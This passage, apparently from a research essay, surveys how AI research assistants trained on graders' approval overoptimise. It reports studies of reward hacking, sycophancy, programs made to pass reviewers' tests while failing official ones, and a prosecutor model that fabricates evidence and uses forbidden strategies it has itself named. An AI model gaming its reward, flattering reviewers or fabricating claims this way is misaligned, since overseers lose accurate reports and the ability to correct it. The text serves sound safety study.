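| Which is clearer to execute? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

When the experts on a goal were unanimous, the trained model won 31 times and lost twice. This is good evidence that training on a model's grades can raise the approval of human experts who spend 45 minutes on the question. The gain was smaller in the share of criteria satisfied, which training had targeted. That share rose from 73.8% to 79.8% by the experts' count.

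The last two rows of the table matter as much as the first, because they show that the trained model's plans covered more but were harder to carry out. If the experts had given only an overall preference, nobody would have noticed the added difficulty. The likely cause is the grader, which scored the plans as more and more economical during training while Claude-4-Sonnet scored them as less so. In the terms introduced earlier, this is a gap between approval and the training reward. The AI researcher learned to overlook unnecessary work, as the grader did.

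No one carried out any of the plans, so the 73.4% for research outcomes reflects predictions by people who had read two documents. Ratings of ideas can fall once someone carries them out.

### When the grader's score stopped tracking other judgments

The trained model's reward rose throughout training. Claude-4-Sonnet, which wasn't used in training, also gave it rising scores at first, but from about step 120 the two graders' scores diverged. Later plans included more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect led the smaller grader, the one supplying the reward, to score the plans too highly. This is overoptimisation, and the next section examines how it generally develops. Goel and colleagues kept the version from step 100 as their main model.

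The held-out graders agreed poorly with the experts, which limits their usefulness. When Claude-4-Sonnet chose between two plans, it matched the experts' majority on 50.0% of goals. GPT-5-Thinking matched it on 75.3% and Gemini-2.5-Pro on 73.9%. The majority vote of all three had a Cohen's kappa of 0.297 with the experts, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a kappa that low, the combined vote is unreliable on a single plan, though it may still detect an average difference over hundreds of plans.

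Goel and colleagues picked step 100 using Claude-4-Sonnet's scores on the criteria rather than its choices between plans, so the 50% figure doesn't directly measure how good the stopping rule was. But Claude-4-Sonnet also agreed only weakly with experts on individual criteria, with a kappa of about 0.13 for the trained model's plans. The human study compared step 100 only with the untrained model, so it shows that the model had improved by then, but not whether experts would have preferred an earlier version or whether their approval would have kept rising after step 120.

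The choice of judge also affects the study's claims about other fields. Goel and colleagues trained separate models on medical papers and on recent preprints, and the jury found that both satisfied more criteria after training. No human experts tested these models. When the same judges instead chose between medical plans written before and after training, Gemini-2.5-Pro chose the trained model's plan 69.1% of the time and GPT-5-Thinking 60.7%, but Claude-4-Sonnet only 28.5%.

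### Citations as approval from a whole field

A developer can use judgments that researchers have already made instead of asking reviewers for new ones. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) treat citations as a research community's approval of a paper. From 2.1 million papers, they formed 720,341 pairs, matched by field and date, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. They then trained models to read both papers' titles and abstracts, reason about them and pick the more cited paper.

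Their 30-billion-parameter judge got 82.7% of a held-out test set right, up from 69.7% before training and slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 Thinking at 81.6%. An answer counted as correct only if the judge picked the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. The judge also scored 83.1% on papers published after its training data and 88.5% at predicting which of two conference submissions had received higher review scores. Highly cited papers and papers that reviewers rate highly seem to share many of the same qualities, at least as far as those are visible in an abstract.

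Citations have advantages over a short review because they come from many people over several years, and some of those people will have tried to use the work. But a paper can also be cited because its topic is popular or because other papers criticise it. In an example from Tong and colleagues, the judge correctly predicts more citations for a paper on an optimisation algorithm than for one on generating training data, partly because algorithms stay in use for longer. That is a reasonable basis for predicting citations, but it is little evidence of whether either method works. The judge's improvement remained after controls for author, institution and topic, though these controls cannot rule out every such influence.

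Tong and colleagues next used a judge to train a second model that reads a paper and proposes a follow-up idea. Scoring one idea in isolation is difficult, so they held a round-robin tournament. The model wrote a group of ideas for the same paper, and the judge compared every idea with every other. For a group of G ideas, the reward for each was

number of comparisons won / (G − 1)

With eight ideas there are 28 comparisons, and an idea that wins five of its seven gets a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71. Because every comparison has one winner, the average reward in a group is always one half, however good or bad the ideas are. The algorithm can still use the rewards to learn which ideas to favour, but to find out whether the ideas are improving, a developer needs to compare them with something fixed, such as ideas from the model before training.

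Tong and colleagues made that comparison with three other language models as evaluators, which judged the trained 30B model's idea to have more potential impact than the untrained model's in 81.5% of cases. The researchers had trained the model with their smaller, 4-billion-parameter judge, which was 77.3% accurate. When they replaced that judge with the same small model before it had learned anything from citations, the resulting ideas still won 73.0% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training against a language model's preferences at all, with a smaller contribution from the citation data.

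These results leave open whether the trained model proposes better research. No human researcher rated its ideas, nobody carried them out, and they have no citations of their own. The evaluators may also share the judge's preferences, since all of them are language models. The evidence that a model can predict citations is much stronger than the evidence that the ideas improved. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that ideas without experimental validation may not have the impact the evaluators predicted.

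### Learning from one researcher, or from expert writing

TIGER, a successor by Gu and colleagues, learns one person's taste instead of a community's. It uses the reward models described above to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write ideas that a particular researcher will like. Its reward has several defences against ideas that only look good. Before the reward model scores an idea, another model rewrites it in neutral language, removing promotional wording and unsupported certainty. A separate quality judge then subtracts up to one point each for weaknesses in faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence.

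The length penalty is zero up to 2,000 characters and rises steadily to 2 points at 4,000. An idea slightly over 2,000 characters therefore loses only a little of its reward, whereas under a fixed limit it would lose all of it.

Comparisons of the complete system with versions that each lacked one part tested which defences mattered. The judge was GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the language models whose taste TIGER had learned. The complete system won 69 of 76 comparisons against the version without the quality judge, 51 against the version without the taste reward, and 45 against the version without neutral rewriting. By this measure, the general quality checks helped more than the personal taste the system was designed to learn. Neutral rewriting is still attractive for alignment proposals because it removes polish easily, but it would not fix proposal B's flaw, which is in the method.

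In the human test, two PhD researchers each compared 30 ideas from their own version of TIGER with 30 from GPT-4.1, a much larger but older model. One preferred TIGER 19 times and the other 17 times. Someone choosing at random would pick TIGER at least 19 times out of 30 about one time in ten, so these results are only weak evidence of a preference. Neither researcher compared their own version with the other's, so the test doesn't show whether the personal training made any difference to people.

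Another approach is to learn the criteria from expert work. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, removed a section from high-quality academic papers and had language models write a replacement. Two leading models, acting as judges, preferred the machine-written section to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and the judge. Under rubrics written by a language model, the machine-written section won every time. Those rubrics were long checklists of the paper's content, so sections that summarised the whole paper scored higher. The plans in Goel and colleagues' study had grown longer under a similar incentive.

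Li and colleagues then revised the instructions for writing rubrics over several rounds, until the expert sections scored higher. On held-out papers, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for expert sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for machine-written ones. The new criteria gave credit for choosing what to include and what to leave out. The researchers then trained a model on rubrics of this kind. In a blind comparison on sections of their own papers, they preferred the trained model to the untrained version 16 times to 2.

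The study concerns writing rather than research plans, and its method assumes that the expert's version is better. A developer could apply the method to plans by collecting proposals from respected alignment researchers, but the rubric would reproduce those researchers' shared mistakes along with their judgment. The rubric might also reflect differences between human and machine text that are unrelated to quality. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by instructing the model that revised the rubrics to ignore superficial signs.

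### When the plans concern alignment

A rubric extracted from a paper is useful because somebody has already solved the problem. This is true of some alignment research. Proposal A, which trains a small model to deny facts it has learned, resembles published experiments, so a language model could extract sensible criteria from them about control groups and held-out facts. But the laboratory wants to know whether the detector will catch lies that a powerful model tells without being instructed to, and no finished paper answers that.

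Without such a paper, the frozen grader has no reference solution and no more information about the problem than the AI researcher whose work it is grading. A developer could extract a rubric from the nearest published work, but the rubric would carry over that work's assumptions. For example, if existing honesty tests are unreliable, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, a rubric that requires every proposal to be evaluated on established honesty tests would reward the use of unreliable tests. Citations don't solve the problem either, because they take years to accumulate, the field is young, and researchers who share a mistaken assumption will cite one another's papers.

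Specialists can still write criteria by hand, which is one way to use a few hundred long reviews to guide thousands of short ones. Suppose a day-long review exposes proposal B's flaw. The laboratory can then ask of every later proposal on lie detection where its labels come from and whether they would still be right if a lie succeeded. A reviewer with these questions could find B's flaw in a few minutes, and a model might be able to as well. Because the flaw is fatal, passing this criterion should be a condition for receiving any reward rather than one mark among ten.

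Such a list covers only flaws that have already been found. Once the question is part of the reward, the AI researcher may also learn to write that its labels are "independently verified" without giving a method that would verify them. The grader then has to check whether the proposed procedure could produce correct labels, which is harder than finding a sentence about them. The laboratory would need to keep commissioning long reviews of new proposals during training, both to find flaws missing from the list and to check whether proposals that pass it have avoided the flaws on it.

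## How far to optimise against the reward

After choosing a reward, a developer has to decide how hard to train on it. At first, proposals that score higher are usually better too. Beyond some point, the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation. That point depends mostly on the kinds of error in the reward.

### Picking the most approved of 100 proposals

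The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The AI researcher writes n proposals and the laboratory keeps the one with the highest approval. Suppose, for illustration, that the true quality of proposals is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Approval is true quality plus reviewers' error, which is independent of quality and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s.

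Approval then has variance 1 + s². The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the winner's approval averages 2.51 × √(1 + s²). Quality makes up 1/(1 + s²) of the variance in approval and, on average, the same share of the winner's approval.

| | Error s = 1 | Error s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 100: approval | 3.55 | 7.93 |
| Best of 100: quality | 1.77 | 0.79 |
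| Best of 10,000: approval | 5.45 | 12.18 |
| Best of 10,000: quality | 2.72 | 1.22 |

With the larger reviewer error, the winning proposal's approval score is more than twice as high as with the smaller error, but its actual quality is less than half as high. A laboratory that saw only the approval scores would therefore prefer the less accurate reviewers.

Choosing from 10,000 proposals instead of 100 still improves quality in both columns of the example, which is reassuring. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same split between quality and noise. They point out that if all errors were noise of this kind, quality would always rise with the reward, and heavy optimisation would at worst be wasteful. In their experiments quality eventually fell, so some of the errors must have been of another kind.

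### Errors that erase the gain or reverse it

The example assumes that very large errors are extremely rare and that errors are unrelated to quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when either assumption fails.

An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. When the sum of two such quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme rather than because both are fairly large. The top-rated proposal therefore has an extreme error, and its quality is about what the laboratory would get by choosing at random. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for every x above 1, and quality is normal as before. The most approved of 100 proposals then has an average quality of about 0.28, and the most approved of 10,000 only about 0.03.

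A KL penalty, which discourages the system from drifting from the starting model, doesn't prevent this. With the same distribution of rewards, one proposal in a million scores above 1,000. If training makes such proposals appear once in a thousand times, the average reward rises by about 2, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006. If the reward were normal with a standard deviation of 1, that divergence could raise the average by about 0.11 at most. Raising the frequency of rewards above a million from one in a trillion to one in a million also adds about 2 to the average, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00001. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that when the error is heavy-tailed, a system can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying almost identical to the starting model and producing work no better than before.

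They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored tens of thousands of random and model-written texts with two open reward models, and searched for texts with extreme scores. The results were broadly consistent with light tails, though one test on random text was ambiguous. This suggests but doesn't establish that the reward models' errors have light tails too. The tests didn't measure the errors of human reviewers.

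A developer can rule out infinite rewards by using a bounded scale, such as 0 to 100 or the share of criteria satisfied. But a bounded scale can't register exceptional value. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, which would ignore huge gains and losses if its reward were capped. Research may be similar, since a few ideas are worth far more than the rest. A proposal that solves a problem outright can't score higher than one that reviewers merely consider excellent.

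Errors related to quality are harder to rule out, and a bounded scale doesn't remove them. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, reviewers judge very good and very bad proposals perfectly but make errors, with a standard deviation of 2, on proposals within one point of average. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but nearly all the highest ratings still go to ordinary proposals that reviewers overrated by chance, because an error of 7 or 8 is far more likely than a quality of 8. As selection gets stronger, the winners' average quality approaches 0 according to the paper. Working through the distributions gives a limit of 1, the top of the range in which reviewers make errors. With either figure, further selection eventually stops helping.

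If the errors favour bad work, selection can do harm. In the example with s = 1, suppose one proposal in a hundred uses proposal B's scheme of training a lie detector on reviewers' marks. The scheme lowers quality by 2 but adds 6 to reviewers' error, so approval rises by 4. The most approved of 10 proposals has an average quality of about 0.8, because most batches of 10 contain no such proposal. This falls to about 0.3 for the best of 100, and to about −0.2 for the best of 10,000, which is worse than picking a proposal at random.

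### Where the curve turned in experiments

Plotting quality against the amount of optimisation takes many ratings, so Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as correct. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against a smaller model's score and used the gold model to score the results.

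Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas described the gold score well:

best-of-n sampling: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a reflects how much each step away from the starting model helps at first, and b reflects how quickly the reward model's errors overtake that benefit. Each method has its own fitted values of a and b. Under the first formula, the score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the second, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at e (about 2.7) times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

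Larger reward models had a smaller b, so developers could optimise against them for longer. More labels helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely did better than chance. A laboratory with only a few hundred long reviews may therefore not be able to fit a useful reward model to them, though today's much stronger starting models may need fewer labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the number of labels, so a developer can't use their formulas to calculate how far to optimise against a reward model trained on 300 reviews.

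Methods that train directly on reviewers' preferences, without a separate reward model, also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. In its experiments, correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

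These formulas are useful mainly for showing the shape of the curve. They come from small models answering ordinary instructions, and Gao and colleagues warn that the trends may no longer hold once a system is capable enough to manipulate its reward deliberately.

### Stopping early

The most direct way to limit optimisation is to save versions of the AI researcher during training, have an independent grader score each one, and keep the version from before the score fell. Goel and colleagues did this when they kept the version from step 100 of their research-plan training.

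The grader has to be independent of the reward. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the same trained models with both a large reward model fitted to the same preference data as the reward and a general language model that had never seen those data. The general language model revealed more overoptimisation. A developer with a few excellent reviewers therefore has to choose between putting their ratings into the reward and keeping them as an independent check on it.

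Independent checks also take a lot of reviews. A laboratory needs about 63 reviewed proposals from each of two saved versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of half a standard deviation in the average rating, at the 5% significance level. At that rate, 300 day-long reviews would cover fewer than five versions. Detecting a fall of a fifth of a standard deviation would take about 390 proposals from each version.

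Stopping somewhat too early loses little of the possible gain. The formulas imply that a developer who stops at half the KL divergence of the peak keeps 91% of the maximum gain with best-of-n sampling and 95% with reinforcement learning. One who continues to twice the peak's KL divergence keeps 83% and 92%, respectively.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It made training settle closer to the starting model but did not change the gold score at any given distance from that model. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty is a convenient way to limit optimisation, but the developer still needs an independent score to decide how strong the penalty should be.

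### Using several reward models

A developer can also fit several reward models and combine their scores. This helps to the extent that the models make different errors. In the selection example, averaging nine reward models with independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 3, reduces the standard deviation of the error to 1. The quality of the highest-scoring of 100 proposals would then rise from 0.79 to 1.77.

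An average score can still be too high if one reward model in the group greatly overrates a bad proposal. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes two more cautious rules. One uses the lowest score in the group, and the other subtracts a penalty from the average based on how much the scores differ, with a larger penalty for larger differences.

In practice, reward models fitted to the same preferences make many of the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models in groups of five. In some groups, the models shared their pretraining, the initial training on general text, and differed only in how the researchers fitted them to the preferences. In others, each model also had its own pretraining run. The researchers used each group to choose the best of several summaries of online posts, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with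 the starting model's. The chosen summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a group that shared its pretraining, and 90% with a separately pretrained group.

Even the separately pretrained groups failed when every member gave high rewards to the same feature. An assistant trained for helpfulness began to write about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length. In another task, where the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Because the members agreed, a cautious rule had no disagreement to detect. An AI researcher rewarded for avoiding unsupported claims could similarly write proposals that predict very little.

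### Collecting fresh ratings

To keep the reward model reliable as the proposals change, the developer can stop periodically, have reviewers rate the latest ones, refit the model to those ratings and continue. If a and b stay constant and distances add up across rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting the same total distance into k rounds raises the final score by

b × d × log k

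The gain comes only from reducing the errors that b describes, which appear when proposals become unlike the rated ones. Ordinary noise, as in the first selection example, remains.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the method over four rounds, again with a larger model in place of the reviewers. After one round, the gold score collapsed when the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds it stayed positive, although some overoptimisation remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Refitting the reward model to ratings from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ratings.

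In the same experiment, Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results when they started each round from the original model and trained it on the improved reward. When they continued from the latest trained model instead, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation. A laboratory that finds a flaw in its reward halfway through training should therefore be prepared to discard the trained AI researcher as well as the reward model.

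### Adding penalties during training

A fixed reward model leaves the AI researcher free to repeat any trick that works. In October 2026, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, introduced a method called Dynalize that looks for such tricks while training is under way. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses along with their scores. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour and describes at most one new habit to penalise. A second, smaller model checks every later response for all the habits on the list. The training reward becomes

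reward model's score − 0.5 × number of listed habits found

The list drops a penalty once sampled responses no longer trigger it. The researchers tried the method on clinical counselling and creative writing, and estimated quality with a separate benchmark for each task.

| | Reward model alone: best | Reward model alone: end | With penalties: best | With penalties: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
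| Creative writing | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the reward rose throughout while the benchmark scores peaked and then fell. In counselling, stopping at that peak would have recovered about two thirds of the final difference between training with and without penalties. In creative writing, it would have recovered about 60%. The penalties also raised the peak, which early stopping can't do. They didn't remove the decline entirely, and the benchmarks only estimate quality.

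Some of the habits were harmless in a single response. About 60% of the counsellor's replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A model that reads 32 replies can detect this repetition, but a reviewer who reads only one can't. Checking alignment proposals in the same way could help, for example by showing that most of them now claim to have "independently verified" labels.

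Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They made about 15,000 new preference pairs, each ranking a response with none of the listed habits above a response with at least one, and added them to roughly 30,000 original examples. A model trained on the new reward still overoptimised, mostly through habits that hadn't appeared before. This is evidence against relying on a single round of corrections, but the experiment didn't test fresh human ratings, because the new pairs came from the old reward model's scores and the list of penalties.

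The method can act only on patterns that have already appeared and that the language model identifies as undesirable. The model could list "Okay" because anyone who reads many replies would notice the habit. The method could penalise proposal B's scheme only if the model detected the flaw that most reviewers missed.

### When the best reviewers share the error

Each of these controls depends on a better judge than the reward being optimised, such as an independent grader, the other reward models in a group, reviewers giving fresh ratings or a language model looking for bad habits. Even a KL penalty needs one, because the developer can't otherwise tell how strong to make it. The controls can keep the reward close to the best judgment available, but they can't correct that judgment. If the best available reviewers share the reward's error, the measured curve never turns down.

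Consider again the example in which one proposal in a hundred uses B's scheme. The laboratory brings in a second panel to check for overoptimisation, but its members are fooled in the same way and give the same ratings. As the laboratory selects from more proposals, the panel's scores and the true quality move apart:

| Proposals to choose from | Second panel's approval | True quality |
|---|---|---|
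| 10 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 7.5 | −0.2 |

The panel sees steady improvement, and its agreement with the first panel makes the result look more secure.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out the problem of labels departing from what people actually want. The gold model is right by definition, so their curves show only how a reward model departs from its labels. As an example of the omitted problem, they mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe a similar danger in repeated retraining, where evaluators and the models they train often converge on the same blind spots instead of removing them.

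A fall in the best reviewers' ratings is therefore a good reason to stop training, but steady or rising ratings aren't evidence that quality is still rising. In the programming experiment described earlier, for example, someone who saw only the reviewers' ratings would have thought the training had succeeded. Sycophancy can also make ratings misleading, because a reviewer who is told what they already believe has little reason to lower the score.

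A laboratory can allow for hidden errors by stopping optimisation well before the measured peak. Judging by the formulas, this should lose little of the measured gain. Stopping early helps when the errors become common only under strong optimisation, as in the example, where choosing from 10 proposals was safer than choosing from 10,000. It helps much less if the starting model already writes plans like B often.

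## Testing whether the system pleases or misleads its reviewers

Rising ratings can mean that an AI researcher's proposals have improved, or only that reviewers find them easier to like. Training can produce sycophancy, where the system fits its proposals to reviewers' favoured theories. A developer can test for this by changing something that shouldn't affect a proposal's claims, such as the reviewer's known opinions, and checking whether the claims change. Training can also produce misleading persuasion, where wrong work becomes more convincing. To detect this, the developer can measure how often reviewers approve proposals that the developer knows to be flawed.

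### Proposals that agree with the reviewer

Suppose a reviewer in the invented case has spent years studying models' internal activity and believes that every lie leaves a trace there. A sycophantic AI researcher would offer this reviewer an internal detector, offer a colleague who distrusts such detectors a test based on interviews, and predict success both times. It is reasonable to adapt a plan to a laboratory's skills and equipment, but claims about what will work shouldn't depend on who is reading.

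*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Sharma and colleagues that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's beliefs, even after controls for truthfulness and other qualities. A reward model trained on such preferences can learn to reward agreement.

The problem reached a mass audience in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) recounts users' complaints that the model validated obviously incorrect claims and reinforced worrying beliefs. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed the behaviour to training that gave too much weight to short-term preference signals.

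### When training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out when training on a reward will increase sycophancy. They consider requests that express a false belief and divide the possible responses into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. Under the objective described earlier, in which β is the price of drifting from the starting model, ideal training multiplies the probability of each response by

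weight = e^(reward/β)

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Let p be the share of responses that endorse the belief before training, and let w₁ and w₀ be the average weights of endorsements and corrections. The share of endorsements after training is

p·w₁ / (p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₀)

Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when w₁ is greater than w₀. Suppose 20% of the starting model's responses endorse the belief, and each scores one point more than any correction. With β = 1, the share of endorsements rises to 40%. Halving β raises it to 65%. If only 1% of the starting model's responses endorsed the belief, the share at β = 1 would be 2.7%, so training has few endorsements to amplify when the model is confident of the right answer whatever the user believes.

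When training is light, the average rewards of endorsements and corrections are enough to predict which will become more common. Heavier training can reverse the result. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 99 in 100 endorsements score −1 and the other scores 6. Endorsements score lower on average, and under light training (β = 10) their share falls slightly, from 20% to 19%. Under heavier training (β = 1) it rises to 52%, because the rare high-scoring endorsements dominate the average weight. A model that passes a sycophancy test early in training may therefore fail the same test later.

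The bias in the reward comes from the reviewers' comparisons between an endorsement and a correction. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits their choices, the reward model scores endorsements higher on average when the average log-odds of choosing the endorsement is above zero. (The log-odds of a probability P is the logarithm of P/(1 − P).) A slight preference for endorsements in most pairs may not be enough, because firm rejection of a few blatant cases can outweigh it. If reviewers choose the endorsement 55% of the time in nine pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth, the average is negative.

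This bias favours whatever the person asking believes, so recruiting reviewers from rival schools of thought won't cancel it. A reward model can learn to give higher scores to support for internal detectors when an enthusiast asks, and to criticism of them when a sceptic does. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request also rates the responses. They haven't tested this, but a laboratory can easily have somebody else rate the responses and keep reviewers' names and opinions out of the requests.

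To measure how common this condition is, the researchers took factual questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored them with public reward models. The responses endorsing the mistake had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring of several responses then made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. The same reward can therefore encourage honesty on one topic and flattery on another, and an overall average would hide the difference.

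The proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief, where

λ = β × log(w₁/w₀)

or zero if that is negative. In the first example λ is 1, which exactly cancels the endorsements' advantage. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the training results that don't increase sycophancy, this one stays closest in KL divergence to what the uncorrected reward would have produced. It should therefore preserve most of the other things that training teaches. In practice a developer would use a single λ for all such requests. The researchers haven't trained a model with their correction, though they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection.

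Penalising the AI researcher for agreeing with reviewers' false beliefs is hard in alignment research because somebody has to know which beliefs are false. That is easy for trivia questions, but many alignment questions are still open, such as whether a detector trained on one kind of lie will catch another. Penalising agreement with every stated view would teach the AI researcher to contradict reviewers who are right. Agreement is also hard to recognise reliably, because a proposal can support a reviewer's theory just by leaving out the evidence against it.

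### Making wrong work more convincing

Misleading persuasion can work even on a reviewer who has no opinion, because it makes errors harder to notice. Besides the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues ran two in which a small model answered questions about long passages, averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). For each question, the model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice, and 35 reviewers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. One experiment used a reward model fitted to people's judgments of such arguments. The other used a general reward model fitted to preferences users expressed on a public site for comparing chatbots.

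Training raised approval in all three experiments with little or no gain in correctness. Wen and colleagues measured persuasion separately by counting how often reviewers approved the model's answers to problems it got wrong both before and after training.

| Experiment | Time per review | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
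| Questions, task-specific reward model | 3 minutes | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 3 minutes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 10 minutes | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Reviewers tried at least as hard after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540). But in the first experiment, they misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than random guessing.

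The reviewers' explanations suggest that the trained model defended wrong answers more consistently, supported them with invented statistics or selective quotations, and wrote wrong programs that were harder to read. Reviewers therefore relied on a few simple tests, which the programs passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test reviewers wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but often failed the first test a reviewer tried.

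Later work cast doubt on the question-answering experiments. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code had cut each passage to 482 tokens. In 86% to 88% of examples, the model could not have worked out the answer from what remained. The reward model never saw the passage. When they reran the original training, their models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

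Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and prompted it to reason before answering. Training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, the reward still rose while accuracy stayed close to chance. They don't count this as reward hacking, since accuracy didn't fall, but a developer would still have seen the reward improve without the answers becoming more accurate. They reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the part with human reviewers.

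The programming experiment had milder faults. Its code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues write in a forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect in this experiment. The original researchers reply in the same post that many training setups truncate text. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long source.

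The critique greatly weakens the evidence that ordinary training on approval produces misleading persuasion by default. But the faulty setup resembles the hardest part of alignment research. The model couldn't find the right answer and the grader couldn't check it, so the main thing left to improve was the argument. An AI researcher faces much the same problem when it has to predict whether a detector tested on small models will work on a powerful one. When the AI researcher and the grader both have access to the evidence, the same kind of training may improve the work instead.

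### Rewarding persuasion directly

An experiment published in October 2026 made persuasion itself the reward. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. A small model acted as prosecutor and had three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger model, using a fixed list of evidence. The juror reported a probability of convicting after each turn, and the prosecutor's reward was

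final probability − initial probability

plus a small bonus for following the required format.

A stubborn juror's belief started at 0.1, so the largest possible shift was 0.9. Over 100 training steps, the average shift achieved by Qwen3-4B rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and the number of claims it fabricated rose from about one per game to more than six. Fabrication also increased in two settings outside the training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. The reward didn't specifically include fabrication. Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts, but the reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest ways of producing them.

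The prosecutor fabricated evidence in 73% of games after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all games after training against a stubborn one. If human reviewers affect training similarly, telling them to be harder to convince could encourage fabrication unless they also check the claims.

The researchers tried several remedies. Describing acceptable and unacceptable strategies in the prompt helped at first, but the effect faded during training. In some cases, the model identified the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning and then used them anyway. Extra training made the model almost perfect at recognising fabrications but did not make it noticeably more honest.

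A direct penalty worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of misaligned strategy, such as fabrication or coercion, that the prosecutor used in a game. They got their best results by combining this penalty with the prompt and some initial training on clean examples from a stronger model. With that combination, Qwen3-4B used 72.1% fewer types of misaligned strategy per game after 200 steps. It was also less persuasive than without penalties, as the juror's shift grew by 31.0% instead of roughly 75%. Coercion declined more than distortion of the facts, which is the greater danger in a research proposal.

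The same model identified these strategies for both the penalty and the final measurement, so some of the measured improvement may reflect strategies it failed to recognise. The juror was also a language model, and people may react differently, though language models can persuade people too. Wei and colleagues cite work by Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) in which language models wrote more effective donation appeals than humans did.

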